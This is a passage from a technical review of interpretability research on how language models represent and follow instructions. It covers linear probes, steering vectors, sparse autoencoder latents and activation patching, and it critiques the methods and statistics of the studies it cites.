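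The link to phrasing mentioned in the previous section comes from a further test by Heo and colleagues. For each of 20 prompts that forbid certain keywords, they made five variants with a more familiar task, five with a simpler instruction and five with the prompt reworded. They then measured how closely the average shift in the model's state from each type of change aligned with the probe's direction. Rewording aligned best in both Llama 2 models, the only two they tested this way. They take this to mean that the way a model encodes a prompt's wording helps determine whether it complies. The result is equally consistent with the probe having picked up wordings that happened to accompany failure. The test measured alignment between vectors, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

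### One general probe against nine specialists

Rocchetti and Ferrara studied the question with a wider range of tasks: character count, word count, JSON format, including a word, excluding a word, topic, sentiment, toxicity and register (formal or informal). For each of three models, they trained a specialist probe on each task and a general probe on all nine. They reasoned that if the model had a shared representation of meeting a constraint, the general probe should do about as well as the specialists.

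The general probe was somewhat less accurate than the specialist probes. Averaging the nine specialist accuracies in the paper's table gives 0.75 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The general probe scored 0.68, 0.72 and 0.63, so the gaps are about 0.07, 0.04 and 0.08. Each figure is an average over types of probe, layers and token positions, with standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.24. Those deviations measure how much accuracy varied between settings, so they don't show that the gap is due to chance. If anything, the averages understate the gap, because they include positions before the reply, where no probe could beat chance on supplied replies. The general probe also stayed below the specialists' best accuracy in all three models.

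Even so, a gap of this size proves little. One linear probe can do fairly well on nine tasks without any shared representation by adding nine separate directions together, provided that the states for each task vary little along the directions for the others. A probe trained on one task can also beat a general probe even when a shared direction exists, because it can use additional cues that work only for that task. Training and testing on the same nine tasks can't distinguish these cases.

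Testing a specialist probe on a task it wasn't trained on is more informative. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that these probes generally transferred poorly, with some exceptions. In Llama, the topic probe reached 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion, which is hard to reconcile with a completely separate mechanism for every task.

But they measured accuracy, which depends on a cut-off. Suppose prompts asking for capitals project onto some direction at 8 when obeyed and 6 when disobeyed, while prompts asking for JSON project at 4 and 2. Obeyed prompts project higher than disobeyed ones for both instructions, but a probe that learned a cut-off of 7 from capitals would classify every JSON reply as a failure and score 50%. So there could be a shared direction even when accuracy transfers poorly. Heo and colleagues used AUROC, which needs no cut-off, so their near-chance results are better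 evidence against a strong general direction.

For their erasure test, Rocchetti and Ferrara used a method called iterative nullspace projection. With sentiment as the source task and topic as the target, it goes as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to tell correct from incorrect replies on the sentiment task, and record its weights.
2. Subtract from every sentiment state its projection on those weights, so that the probe gives every state the same score.
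3. Train a new probe on what remains, record its weights and subtract again. Stop when a new probe's test accuracy falls below 55%.
4. Combine the recorded weights. The space they span is the rowspace, and everything at right angles to it is the nullspace.
5. Take the states for the topic task, keep only the part in the nullspace, and run the topic probe on them.

The score is the drop in accuracy divided by the original margin over chance. If the topic probe fell from 90% to 70%, with chance at 50%, the normalised drop would be 0.20 ÷ 0.40, or 0.5. Several rounds of removal are necessary because a model can store the same information along many directions, and a new probe could still use the others if only the first were removed.

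Rocchetti and Ferrara found that removing one probe's information caused a sizeable drop in another's performance in only a few cases, and the dependence was often one-way. In Llama, for instance, the topic probe relied on information from sentiment and word exclusion. Removing the general probe's information hardly affected most specialist probes. They take these results as evidence that the tasks do not depend on a common representation.

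That inference is weaker if the model's state holds both a shared signal and a task-specific one, because a specialist probe could use the task-specific signal and still work after the shared one is removed. The procedure may also remove different numbers of directions for different tasks, and removing 50 directions does more damage to Qwen's 896-dimensional state than to Llama's 4,096-dimensional one. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of a drop comes only from the number removed.

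Tasks are also hard to compare because probes decode them best at different layers. Probes decoded character count, word count, JSON and word exclusion with over 90% accuracy within the first layers, while accuracy for sentiment, topic and toxicity peaked later. Comparing an early task with a later one can mean applying a subspace from one layer to states from another, which Rocchetti and Ferrara acknowledge may add noise. Mismatched layers would make related tasks look independent.

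### Whether the signal comes before the reply

The two studies appear to contradict each other about when compliance can be predicted. Heo and colleagues could predict it from the end of the prompt. In Rocchetti and Ferrara's study, accuracy was near 50% at the connectors, rose sharply once the reply began, stayed between 85 and 95% throughout the reply and peaked at the token that ends it. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor a constraint while writing and don't plan for it beforehand.

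The result at the connectors was at chance because the experiment used supplied replies, which cannot reveal planning, as the previous section explained. The experiment therefore does not support the claim about planning, and it does not conflict with the findings of Heo and colleagues.

The same difference in design explains why, midway through the reply, Heo and colleagues' probes fell to between 0.54 and 0.58 while Rocchetti and Ferrara's did very well. Rocchetti and Ferrara made their incorrect replies by swapping in correct replies to a different version of the prompt, so that a good 20-word sentence became a failed answer to a request for five words. A swapped reply is often recognizably wrong early on, as when a request for sports news gets an article about business. Heo and colleagues studied failures in replies the models wrote themselves. Many of these failures would not be visible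 halfway through, because a missing keyword or a required closing sentence could still appear. Heo and colleagues also suggest that mid-reply states mostly carry information about the next token. Rocchetti and Ferrara did show that a model's states reflect whether the text so far fits the instruction.

A signal that predicts compliance before the reply begins does not establish that the model has planned whether to comply, because the probe may be detecting anything about the prompt that makes failure likely, such as the kind of instruction or its wording. The prompt's familiarity is a less likely explanation. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, could predict compliance, and its accuracy was close to chance.

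A failed linear probe wouldn't rule out a signal either. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on states from the end of the prompt to predict whether models would succeed at their tasks. Under ordinary decoding, small neural networks did little or no better than linear probes. But for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64 and the neural network 0.76. Success at a task isn't the same as following an instruction, but models that reason at length before answering may well carry information about compliance in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. Subtle failures are also hard to detect. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo and colleagues, 2025) found that internal states improved estimates of whether a model had complied, but remained inadequate in more complex cases.

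## Steering with a separate vector for each instruction

Steering, unlike probing, can show that a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Probes for a general compliance direction failed on new kinds of instruction, so the next candidate is a separate direction for each instruction. Work on a related behaviour offers a precedent. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction, though later work found that refusal has more structure than this.

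### Building and scaling the vector

Stolfo and colleagues record the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of each request x and of its version with the instruction, x⁺, and average the difference over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

u = v ÷ ‖v‖

Researchers call this method difference in means. The direction u says nothing about how far to push. For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues set the distance by asking how far along u the state normally lies when a prompt contains the instruction. They call that average z̄ and push each new state x′ until it reaches it:

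z̄ = (1/N) Σ xᵢ⁺·u

c = z̄ − x′·u

new state = x′ + c·u

Suppose prompts that ask for capitals have a mean projection of 12 on the capitals direction, and the current state has a projection of 3. Then c = 12 − 3 = 9, and the method adds 9 units along that direction. If the current projection were 14, c would be −2, and the method would subtract 2 units.

The intervention applies at a single layer but at every token, including those the model generates. It gives every token the same projection, a value measured at the end of the prompt, whether or not the model would normally have that value in the middle of a reply. For prompts that already contain the written instruction, c averages about zero at the last token, because z̄ is the average for prompts of that type. If steering still helps with these prompts, the improvement must come mostly from other tokens or from prompts where the instruction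 registered weakly.

To choose the layer, Stolfo and colleagues tested several on a separate set of validation prompts. They discarded any layer where steering produced text that GPT-2, a small model, could predict too easily, which is a sign of repetition. From the rest, they chose the layer with the best compliance. If no layer improved on the unsteered model, they didn't steer for that instruction. When they steered for capitals without the written instruction in the prompt, they chose layer 28 in Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and layer 11 in Gemma 2 2B. With the written instruction, they chose layer 8 in Gemma 2 9B. I wouldn't infer much from these numbers about where a model keeps the instruction, because they used only eight validation prompts per instruction and broke ties in favour of the earliest layer.

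### What the vectors could do

Stolfo and colleagues report that steering raised compliance with IFEval's format instructions from about 10%, the rate of accidental compliance, to about 30% when the prompt didn't contain the instruction. With the instruction in the prompt, compliance was between 60% and 90% before steering, and steering noticeably improved it in two of the four models.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reran the experiment with the original code. The table gives its exact figures for the percentage of replies that followed the instruction, averaged over the types of instruction.

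| Model | Neither | Vector only, Stolfo and colleagues | Vector only, rerun by Heyman and Vandeputte | Written instruction only | Both, Stolfo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 30.1 | 29.0 | 72.5 | 78.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 66.8 | 76.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 14.1 | 19.8 | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 28.9 | 30.8 | 85.7 | 86.6 |

The "about 30%" figure describes three of the models, but Mistral reached only half of that. Gemma 2 2B's result also changed by nine points in the rerun, so small differences between models may not mean much.

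The averages combine instructions whose vectors steered well with others whose vectors had no effect. In Phi-3, the vectors for lower case and for highlighted text worked well. The vector for ending with a given sentence did not, probably because each prompt specifies a different sentence and averaging removes the information about which one to use. For the instruction to answer with one of three fixed phrases, steering didn't help at any layer in any model.

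Length behaved differently from format. Stolfo and colleagues built one vector for brevity, from instructions such as "Be concise", rather than one for each word count, and set its strength by hand. Asked for a film plot, Phi-3 wrote 324 words with no steering, 228 at strength 5, 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. At strength 20, the vector also made the model more likely to keep to a written limit of one to five sentences. The vector adjusts length in general, and a shorter reply is more likely to meet an upper limit, so the vector doesn't need to encode the specific number of sentences to have this effect.

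For individual words, 20 example requests were enough to build a vector that made a chosen word appear more often. To exclude a word, Stolfo and colleagues first built vectors from instructions such as "ensure the word does not appear in the answer", but these raised the scores of the word they were meant to suppress. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked instead. The original exclusion vector evidently represented the word but not, in any usable form, the negation. At least in this case, the steering vector was closer to the topic of the instruction than to the instruction itself, and the model must combine the word with the negation somewhere that the vector doesn't reach.

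Two steering vectors can work at once. Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 with one pair of vectors for format and length, and another for writing in lower case and avoiding a given word. Compliance rose for both instructions in each pair. They added the vectors at different layers because earlier work had little success merging several into one. The result is consistent with instructions having separate directions that interfere little with each other, although the instructions in these pairs didn't conflict.

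GPT-4o checked quality by writing up to five yes-or-no questions about each request and answering them for each reply. Steering lowered the scores slightly, by about as much as writing the same instruction in the prompt. Quality fell further in some individual replies. When steered towards capitals, Phi-3 wrote a numbered list about a film villain that IFEval's program would have passed, even though the later items alternated between calling her redemption "A MIRACLE" and "A TEACHING".

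Vectors computed from an instruction-tuned model also worked in its base model. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, they worked better than vectors computed from the base model itself. This may mean that the base model's later layers can already turn the state these vectors create into formatted text, and that tuning mainly makes that state cleaner or easier to produce. However, the experiment covers only two sizes of one model and doesn't rule out that tuning also changed the later layers.

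### Why the vector falls short of the words

In the original figures, steering closed between 13% (Mistral) and 35% (Gemma 2 2B) of the gap between prompts without the instruction and prompts with it. The remaining gap could mean that models don't represent instructions as directions, or only that the method uses those directions badly.

This is partly because five of the format types in the test need an argument, such as the number of sections, which a single averaged vector can't supply. Others went unsteered because no layer had helped on the validation prompts. But Heyman and Vandeputte found a further problem with applying a constant push at every token. They took a reply that the model had written under an instruction and ran the model on it twice, once after the prompt with the instruction and once after the prompt without it. They then subtracted the states token by token to measure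 what the instruction contributed at each point, and found that its contribution was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. The published illustration is for an instruction to flatter the user, but they observed the same pattern for other behaviours and models.

For capitals this seems plausible, because once the reply has begun "MESSI WAS BORN", the preceding text already makes more capitals likely and the output depends less on the instruction. Stolfo's method still holds the projection at 12 throughout the reply.

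Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the state:

new state = A + α · ReLU(A·w + b) · z

Here A is the state at a token, z is the steering vector, and α is an overall strength, fixed at 1 for the format test. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. With α at 1, the method adds nothing if A·w + b is −2 and adds three times z if it is 3. Training sets w, b and z. The formula describes one extra neuron that takes its input along w and writes its output along z.

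With this change, a single vector at a single layer reached 55% to 66% compliance in the four models. A vector trained in the same way but added at constant strength reached 11% to 19%, so a large part of the original shortfall comes from keeping the strength constant. Adding constant vectors at every layer also helped, reaching 37% to 69%. With both changes, compliance ranged from 61% to 72%, close to the written instruction in every model except Gemma 2 9B, where the written instruction reached 86%.

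These figures are stronger evidence for directions than the original 30%, but the vectors are less closely tied to what the model normally does. Training rewarded only the output, so it could settle on any vector that produces the right text, including one that never occurs in an ordinary run. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained a version to reproduce the internal states that the written instruction causes. At a single layer, that version reached only 22% to 48%. For several instruction types, training barely brought the steered states closer to the real ones, and they conclude that one direction cannot capture what the prompt does in those cases. Reproducing the states at all layers raised the range to 49% to 71%. This may be because the model keeps adding to the state at each layer as it attends to the instruction, but the all-layer version also has many more parameters to train.

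A separate comparison is more direct, though it tested personality traits instead of formats. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding a single vector at one layer moved the model's state at that layer further from the state produced by an actual instruction than it was without steering. The steered state moved closer to the instructed one in later layers, as if the model partly corrected the change, but the reply could still show the trait.

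Steering shows that a direction is sufficient for part of the behaviour, but not that the model uses that direction to follow written instructions. The small gains from adding Heo and colleagues' probe directions have the same limit. Removing the direction's contribution would be a better test. A researcher could keep "in capital letters" in the prompt, hold the projection on the capitals direction at its level in requests without that instruction, and check whether the model still writes in capitals. If it does, it has another way to produce them.

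### One feature or a set

A difference in means is a single vector, but it may be the sum of several things the model represents separately. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for splitting a state into such parts. It is a second network, trained on the first one's states, with two steps. An encoder turns the state z into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero:

a = σ(z·W_enc + b_enc)

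A decoder then rebuilds the state by adding up fixed vectors in those strengths:

SAE(z) = a·W_dec + b_dec

The function σ sets weak entries to zero. Each fixed vector, together with its strength, is called a latent or feature. If the method works well, the strengths of a few latents can describe a state of thousands of numbers, with perhaps one latent for French and another for questions. Researchers guess what a latent stands for from the texts that activate it, and they can steer the model by adding the latent's vector to the state.

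He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, used sparse autoencoder latents to steer Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to translate, summarise or include a keyword. The autoencoders had about 65,000, 131,000 and 32,000 latents, respectively. The researchers wrote each instruction in six ways, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese, because a vector built from one phrasing hardly worked for another. They scored each latent by the share of 800 samples in which it was active only with the instruction. They then steered the model by adding the highest-scoring latents, each at its average strength.

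For translation into French, steering with a single latent never produced a translation, even when the latent responded to texts about translating and languages. Results stayed near zero with up to five latents and peaked at 15, where about a quarter of the replies followed the instruction fully. They were worse with 30. He et al. conclude that an instruction consists of several concepts and needs a set of features.

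There are several reasons to doubt that conclusion. Each latent is added at its usual strength, so fifteen latents also steer the model more strongly than one, and the comparison can't separate the effect of their number from that of their combined strength. The method also worked properly only in the last layer. On a looser measure, accuracy in Gemma 2 2B fell from 64% with latents from the last layer to 33% with latents from one layer earlier, and latents from layers before that produced repetitive text. As with the last-layer steering of Heo and colleagues, no later layer processes the change, so the fifteen latents may reflect which words a French translation needs more than how the model represents the instruction.

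A reply can pass the looser measure by containing keywords from the instruction, even if it doesn't carry the instruction out. One reply that passed began "French Translation:" and then asked somebody to translate the translation into French. It seems to bring up translation without translating anything, similar to what happened with the forbidden words.

Steering still worked in the two Gemma models when the steering strengths moved one standard deviation from their averages, but in Llama it failed beyond a tenth of a standard deviation.

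Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with single latents. Without any written instruction, either of two latents produced lower-case replies 91% or 92% of the time, compared with 96% for the difference-in-means vector and only 80% for the written instruction. For JSON, the best single latent reached 44%, against 98% for the difference in means. Whether one feature is enough seems to depend on the instruction, the steering strength and perhaps how finely the autoencoder splits features. Xie used a much larger multiplier on single latents than on the difference in means, and studied formats, whereas He and colleagues mostly studied translation, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

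The latents' labels were a poor guide to their effects. The two latents that produced lowercase text had automatically generated descriptions about audio and punctuation. One of the three latents described as about JSON produced no valid JSON.

Xie's JSON result also seems inconsistent with that of Stolfo and colleagues, who found no layer in the same model where their JSON vector helped without the written instruction. Both vectors are differences in means, but Xie used layer 31 and a fixed multiplier, while Stolfo and colleagues scaled their vector to match the average projection. Either the layer or the scaling could account for the difference, so a failure to steer is weak evidence that a direction doesn't exist.

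### When steering fails

Some steering failures can be predicted from the examples used to build the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how well the differences between paired prompts agree, using their mean cosine with the average difference. It finds that higher agreement predicts more successful steering, and attributes unreliability mainly to inconsistent directions, not inconsistent sizes. For example, if two pairs of prompts give the differences (3, 4) and (4, 3), their average is (3.5, 3.5), and each has a cosine of 0.99 with it. If the differences are (3, 4) and (3, −4), the average is (3, 0), the cosines fall to 0.6, and the vector loses the second component, which was the larger part of each difference. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) pursues the same idea with further measures,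 such as how far apart the two groups of states are relative to their spread.

The measure takes little compute and is easy to apply to formatting constraints, though neither work is specifically about them. I expect high agreement for instructions to write in capitals, which require the same thing whatever the request, and low agreement for instructions about closing sentences.

The quality of a vector also depends on where in the text the researcher records the states. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) finds that, in three instruction-tuned models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters, states recorded just before the model carries out a behaviour make better vectors than states chosen from text that displays the behaviour. For an instruction to write in capitals, that would favour the end of the prompt over the middle of a reply already in capitals.

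Even a good vector needs a suitable strength, which varies from one input to the next. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to predict from the model's states, before the model has finished its reply, whether a steering attempt will succeed.

*Who is In Charge?* shows that steering too strongly can produce confusing results. Siqi Zeng gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct two incompatible demands, one from the user and one in the system prompt, which the developer writes and which should take priority. Models often obey the wrong one, yet they readily obey a demand that the prompt presents as the majority view. Zeng therefore subtracted the average state for system-user conflicts from the average for majority-view conflicts, hoping that the resulting vector would strengthen obedience to the system prompt. Instead, it seemed to strengthen instruction following regardless of who gave the instruction.

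The examples support a weaker claim. In one, the system prompt demanded at least ten uses of "like" and the user fewer than two. Strong steering produced 20 uses. With the roles reversed, the same steering produced 339, mostly by repeating one broken phrase. The vector pushed towards "like" both times, and because the two demands were opposites, nearly any push would have satisfied one of them. In another example, the system prompt asked for fewer than five words and the user for at least 30. As the strength rose, the published replies shrank from full paragraphs to 29 words and then to nine, when they no longer answered the question. None of those shorter replies met either demand. The random vectors also raised compliance, and they too shortened replies at high strength. The study is poor evidence for a general compliance direction because it has only a handful of cases and its control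 had similar effects.

Some newer methods adapt the intervention to the input. *IDEEA* (2026) sorts recorded states into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the current state, and applies that cluster's direction in a selected set of attention heads. If such a method beats a single vector on an instruction, one direction is too simple an account of how the model follows that instruction. The model could still have a circuit that reads several local directions.

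Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, change how strongly the model attends to the instruction's words instead of adding a vector. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. They multiply the keys of the instruction's tokens by a constant. At each step, they accept the modified prediction only if its most likely word was reasonably likely without the modification. Otherwise, they halve the number of modified layers and try again.

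The model met every instruction on 78.8% of IFEval prompts, up from 73.5%. The acceptance rule seems to matter. On arithmetic problems with a required format, an earlier method that boosts attention to the instruction raised correct formatting from 79% to 99% but lowered correct answers from 83% to 38%. Kang and Kim got 99% correct formatting and 87% correct answers. Their gain depends on the model attending to the written instruction, whereas a steering vector added to a request without the instruction doesn't rely on that attention.

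## Patching the model's state at the end of the instruction

A steering vector is usually an average over many prompts, so the model may never produce that exact vector in an ordinary run. Activation patching avoids this problem by copying a state that the model did produce. If a model forms a summary of an instruction before it reads the query, copying that summary into a run without the instruction should make the model follow the instruction.

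### How a patch works

Bigoulaeva and colleagues used the instruction "Given an adjective, state its antonym." With "fast" as an invented query, their procedure goes as follows:

1. In the source run, the model reads the instruction and then "fast". At one layer, the researcher saves the residual stream state at the instruction's final full stop, before the query begins.
2. In the target run, the model reads only a filler token and "fast". The researcher records how highly the model scores "slow".
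3. In the patched run, the model reads the filler and "fast" again, but the researcher overwrites the filler's state at that layer with the saved one. The rest of the model runs as usual.
4. The effect of the patch is the score for "slow" in the patched run minus its score in the target run.

The score can be a logit, the number the model gives a token before converting its scores into probabilities. It can also be a reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer is the model's first choice, 0.5 if it is the second and 0.1 if it is the tenth. Bigoulaeva and colleagues rely mainly on reciprocal rank, because a copied state with unusually large values can raise the logits of all tokens at once. Other studies use accuracy, which is stricter because it counts only correct replies.

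Almost any change to the filler could affect the answer, so a higher score doesn't prove that the copied state carried the instruction. The most useful negative control is to copy a state from a different instruction. For example, a state from "state its comparative form" should favour "faster" over "slow". Bigoulaeva and colleagues don't describe such a control.

Wessel (2026) ran several controls in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, though with examples instead of instructions. The model had to complete a pattern of three arbitrary tokens, in which the last token could repeat either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Without examples, Gemma 2 2B completed the pattern as ABA 1% of the time. Copying in the outputs of 16 of its 208 attention heads from a run with ten ABA examples raised this to 56%. With randomly chosen heads, the rate was below 1%. When the copied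 outputs came from a run with ABB examples, the model mostly completed the pattern as ABB, so the copied outputs determined which rule it followed.

### States that carry a task learned from examples

Two lines of work from 2023 showed that a compact state can encode a whole task. In one, Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced task vectors. They gave a model several questions with answers, followed by an unrelated dummy question, and saved the state at the last token before the dummy question's answer. They then gave the model a new question without examples and replaced the state at the corresponding token with the saved one. This made the model perform the task shown in the original examples.

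Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors, which they built from the outputs of attention heads. They averaged each head's output over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, inserted one head's average output at a time, and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that raised this probability most, and the researcher adds it to the residual stream.

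These vectors carry much of a task but not all of it. In *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 57 simple tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. The model scored 10% with no examples and 77% with ten. Task vectors reached 59% and function vectors 33%. Park and colleagues then trained one weight per head to control how far each head's output moved towards its average from runs with examples. This method reached 90% with a change at a single token. The training used more labelled data than the ten examples in a prompt, so the higher score doesn't show that the state contains more than the examples do. The result does suggest that function vectors fall short partly because they use the wrong heads or the wrong strengths. Tasks tended to share important heads only when they were similar.

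Wessel's experiments also show that such a vector can depend on a circuit. Adding a function vector for the ABA rule at 25 times its original size raised Gemma's accuracy without examples from 1% to 86%. When Wessel also zeroed the outputs of nine later heads, which normally retrieve the token that the rule calls for, accuracy fell to 13%. Zeroing the seven heads that normally infer the rule lowered accuracy only to 65%, so the vector largely replaced their output. Steering alone or head removal alone would not have revealed both the direction and the circuit.

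### Instructions and examples rely on partly different heads

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) built function vectors from instructions as well as examples. They used 50 datasets of simple tasks and focused on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. A much larger Llama model wrote the instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each task. Instead of shuffled examples, they used random text, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks.

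The instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the 20 most effective heads for instructions and the 20 most effective for examples had only seven heads in common in the two 3B models and four in the two 8B models. The 8B models each have 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average. The overlap is well above chance but too small for instructions and examples to share a single mechanism.

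Individual instruction heads had smaller effects than individual example heads, which suggests that the effect is spread across more heads. Smaller effects also mean that noise could partly determine which heads rank in the top 20. However, the lists changed little between short and long instructions or between the three kinds of uninformative text, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

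Davidson and colleagues combined heads found using instructions with outputs recorded using examples, then tried the reverse. The first combination generally worked better, which suggests that instruction heads play a small part in learning from examples, while example heads contribute less to following instructions.

Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy more than adding either one alone. Some of the gain came from making a larger change to the model's state, since adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models. The two vectors may also carry different information.

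OLMo 2 7B's developers released the model after each training stage, which allowed a comparison between stages. Example vectors worked at every stage. Instruction vectors were weaker in the base model. They improved after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on sample answers, and again after preference tuning, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference.

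### What the state at the end of an instruction can do

In a paper at the Association for Computational Linguistics' conference in July 2026, Bigoulaeva and colleagues studied the base, supervised and preference-tuned versions of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Besides the antonym and comparative tasks, they used a second pair with shared queries, in which the model must either give an animal's typical colour or say whether it can fly. Four more tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, involve interpreting metaphors, working out whether a reply means yes or no, counting objects and spotting sarcasm.

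The researchers copied the state at one layer or at two layers together, and for the 1B models they also tried three. The number of combinations grows quickly. The 1B model's 16 layers give 120 pairs and 560 triples, and the 7B model's 32 layers give 496 pairs and 4,960 triples.

On the four paired tasks, the best patches of one or two layers raised the average reciprocal rank by 0.04 to 0.17 in the 1B models and by 0.01 to 0.13 in the 7B models. These gains are modest. A gain of 0.14 could mean that every right answer moved from about 100th place to about seventh, or that 14% of them moved to first place while the rest stayed far down.

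Results on the four BIG-bench tasks were weaker. In the tuned 1B models, no patch of one or two layers raised the reciprocal rank by more than 0.01 on any task. In the supervised 7B model, patching one pair of layers raised it by 0.14 for sarcasm, but gains for the yes-or-no replies and object counting were at most 0.01. These results add little support for the summary, but they don't show that it was missing, because a small gain could mean that the answer already ranked highly without the instruction.

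The near-perfect probe results have a similar limit. The researchers trained and tested the probes on 200 rewordings of each instruction. Since most rewordings of an antonym instruction will mention opposites in some form, a probe could succeed by detecting vocabulary.

### Before the query or just before the answer

Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe instruction processing as eager, meaning the model forms its summary before it reads the query. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for tasks learned from examples. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on prompts that alternated "Q:" and "A:", and repeated the main tests on three Qwen3 models.

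The researchers copied the state at each of several formatting tokens into the same token of a prompt without examples. Copying the state at the colon just before the answer usually restored performance on the task. In most tasks, copying the state at any of the other formatting tokens, including the "Q" and the colon before the query, restored almost none. Yet a linear classifier could identify the task from the states at nearly all of these tokens once the prompt contained a complete example.

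The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Li and colleagues counted only exactly correct answers, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues counted any improvement in rank. Moving the right answer from 100th to seventh place would count as a success only in Bigoulaeva and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues also partly restored the task by copying the state at the colon after "Q", which comes before the query, into the colon before the answer. Some usable information was therefore present before the query, even if the model didn't normally use it from that position.

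Instructions and examples may also differ in when the model can finish working out the task. "State its antonym" specifies the task completely by the full stop, whereas each new example adds evidence. Li and colleagues tested 14 simple tasks, and in most of them vectors taken after more examples worked better. The exceptions were two counting tasks, in which vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. A fair comparison of instructions and examples would use the same tasks, copy states from the same positions and measure accuracy for both.

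In their tests with longer answers, the effect of a single patch often faded after the first answer. The tasks were to give three antonyms, name three capital cities, or apply a different operation to each word. The effect was weakest when the operations differed, because the copied state usually supported only the first one. The model formed usable states for the later operations at the commas between answers. An instruction to write in capital letters applies the same rule throughout, so the effect of patching it may last longer, but a test that scores only the first word couldn't show this.

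### When two layers do more than their sum

Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the states at the end of the instruction "instruction vectors". Their central claim is that these vectors are superadditive, meaning that copying two layers together has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of copying each alone. They take this as evidence that the layers interact nonlinearly, even though a linear probe can read the instruction from each layer.

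Reciprocal rank can produce this result even if the underlying effects simply add. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 4, nine other tokens have logits between 7.1 and 7.9, and two patches each raise the answer's logit by 2. Either patch alone brings the answer to 6, which leaves it in tenth place. Together they bring it to 8 and first place. The logit changes add exactly, but reciprocal rank doesn't change with either patch alone and rises by 0.9 with both. Conversely, if either patch alone were enough to reach first place, adding the second would not raise the reciprocal rank any further.

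Measuring logits avoids this problem, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that two-layer patches also beat single layers on this measure. However, this is a weaker result than beating the sum of the two layers' separate effects. The table compares the average effects of some of these patches. The paper lists only the ten best results for each model and task, so "at most" marks single layers that didn't make the list. Layer numbers start at zero.

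| Model and task | Measure | Layers | Each alone | Sum | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1B, can it fly? | Reciprocal rank | 4 and 8 | At most 0.05 each | At most 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Base 1B, animal colour | Reciprocal rank | 6 and 7 | 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Base 1B, animal colour | Logit | 6 and 14 | 0.55 and at most 0.37 | At most 0.92 | 1.15 |
| Preference-tuned 7B, can it fly? | Logit | 0 and 1 | 4.05 and 3.44 | 7.49 | 4.41 |
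| Base 1B, antonym | Logit | 3 and 5 | −5.42 and −6.17 | −11.59 | −6.29 |

The third row shows superadditivity that reciprocal rank can't explain. In the second and fourth rows, patching the two layers together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the last row, the combined effect exceeds the sum only because both patches did harm and the harm overlapped. Counting this as superadditive would be misleading, since the second patch made the result slightly worse.

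The missing control also matters because the falls of five or six logits may be partly due to disruption unrelated to the instruction. In the target run, the filler is the first token of the prompt, and language models often attend heavily to the first token whatever it contains, so overwriting its state may disrupt the model. Copying a state from a different instruction would cause similar disruption, so comparing the two patches would help isolate the instruction's effect.

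The statistical test doesn't resolve the question. For each of 100 samples, Bigoulaeva and colleagues recorded a 1 if the pair's effect on reciprocal rank was at least as large as the sum, and a 0 otherwise. They then ran t-tests and reported that the inequality held significantly for all models and tasks. Many of the t-values are close to −985. If half of the samples had met the condition, the average would be 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing that average with 50 instead of 0.5 would give a t-value of −985, and a test against 50 would look overwhelmingly significant whatever the data.

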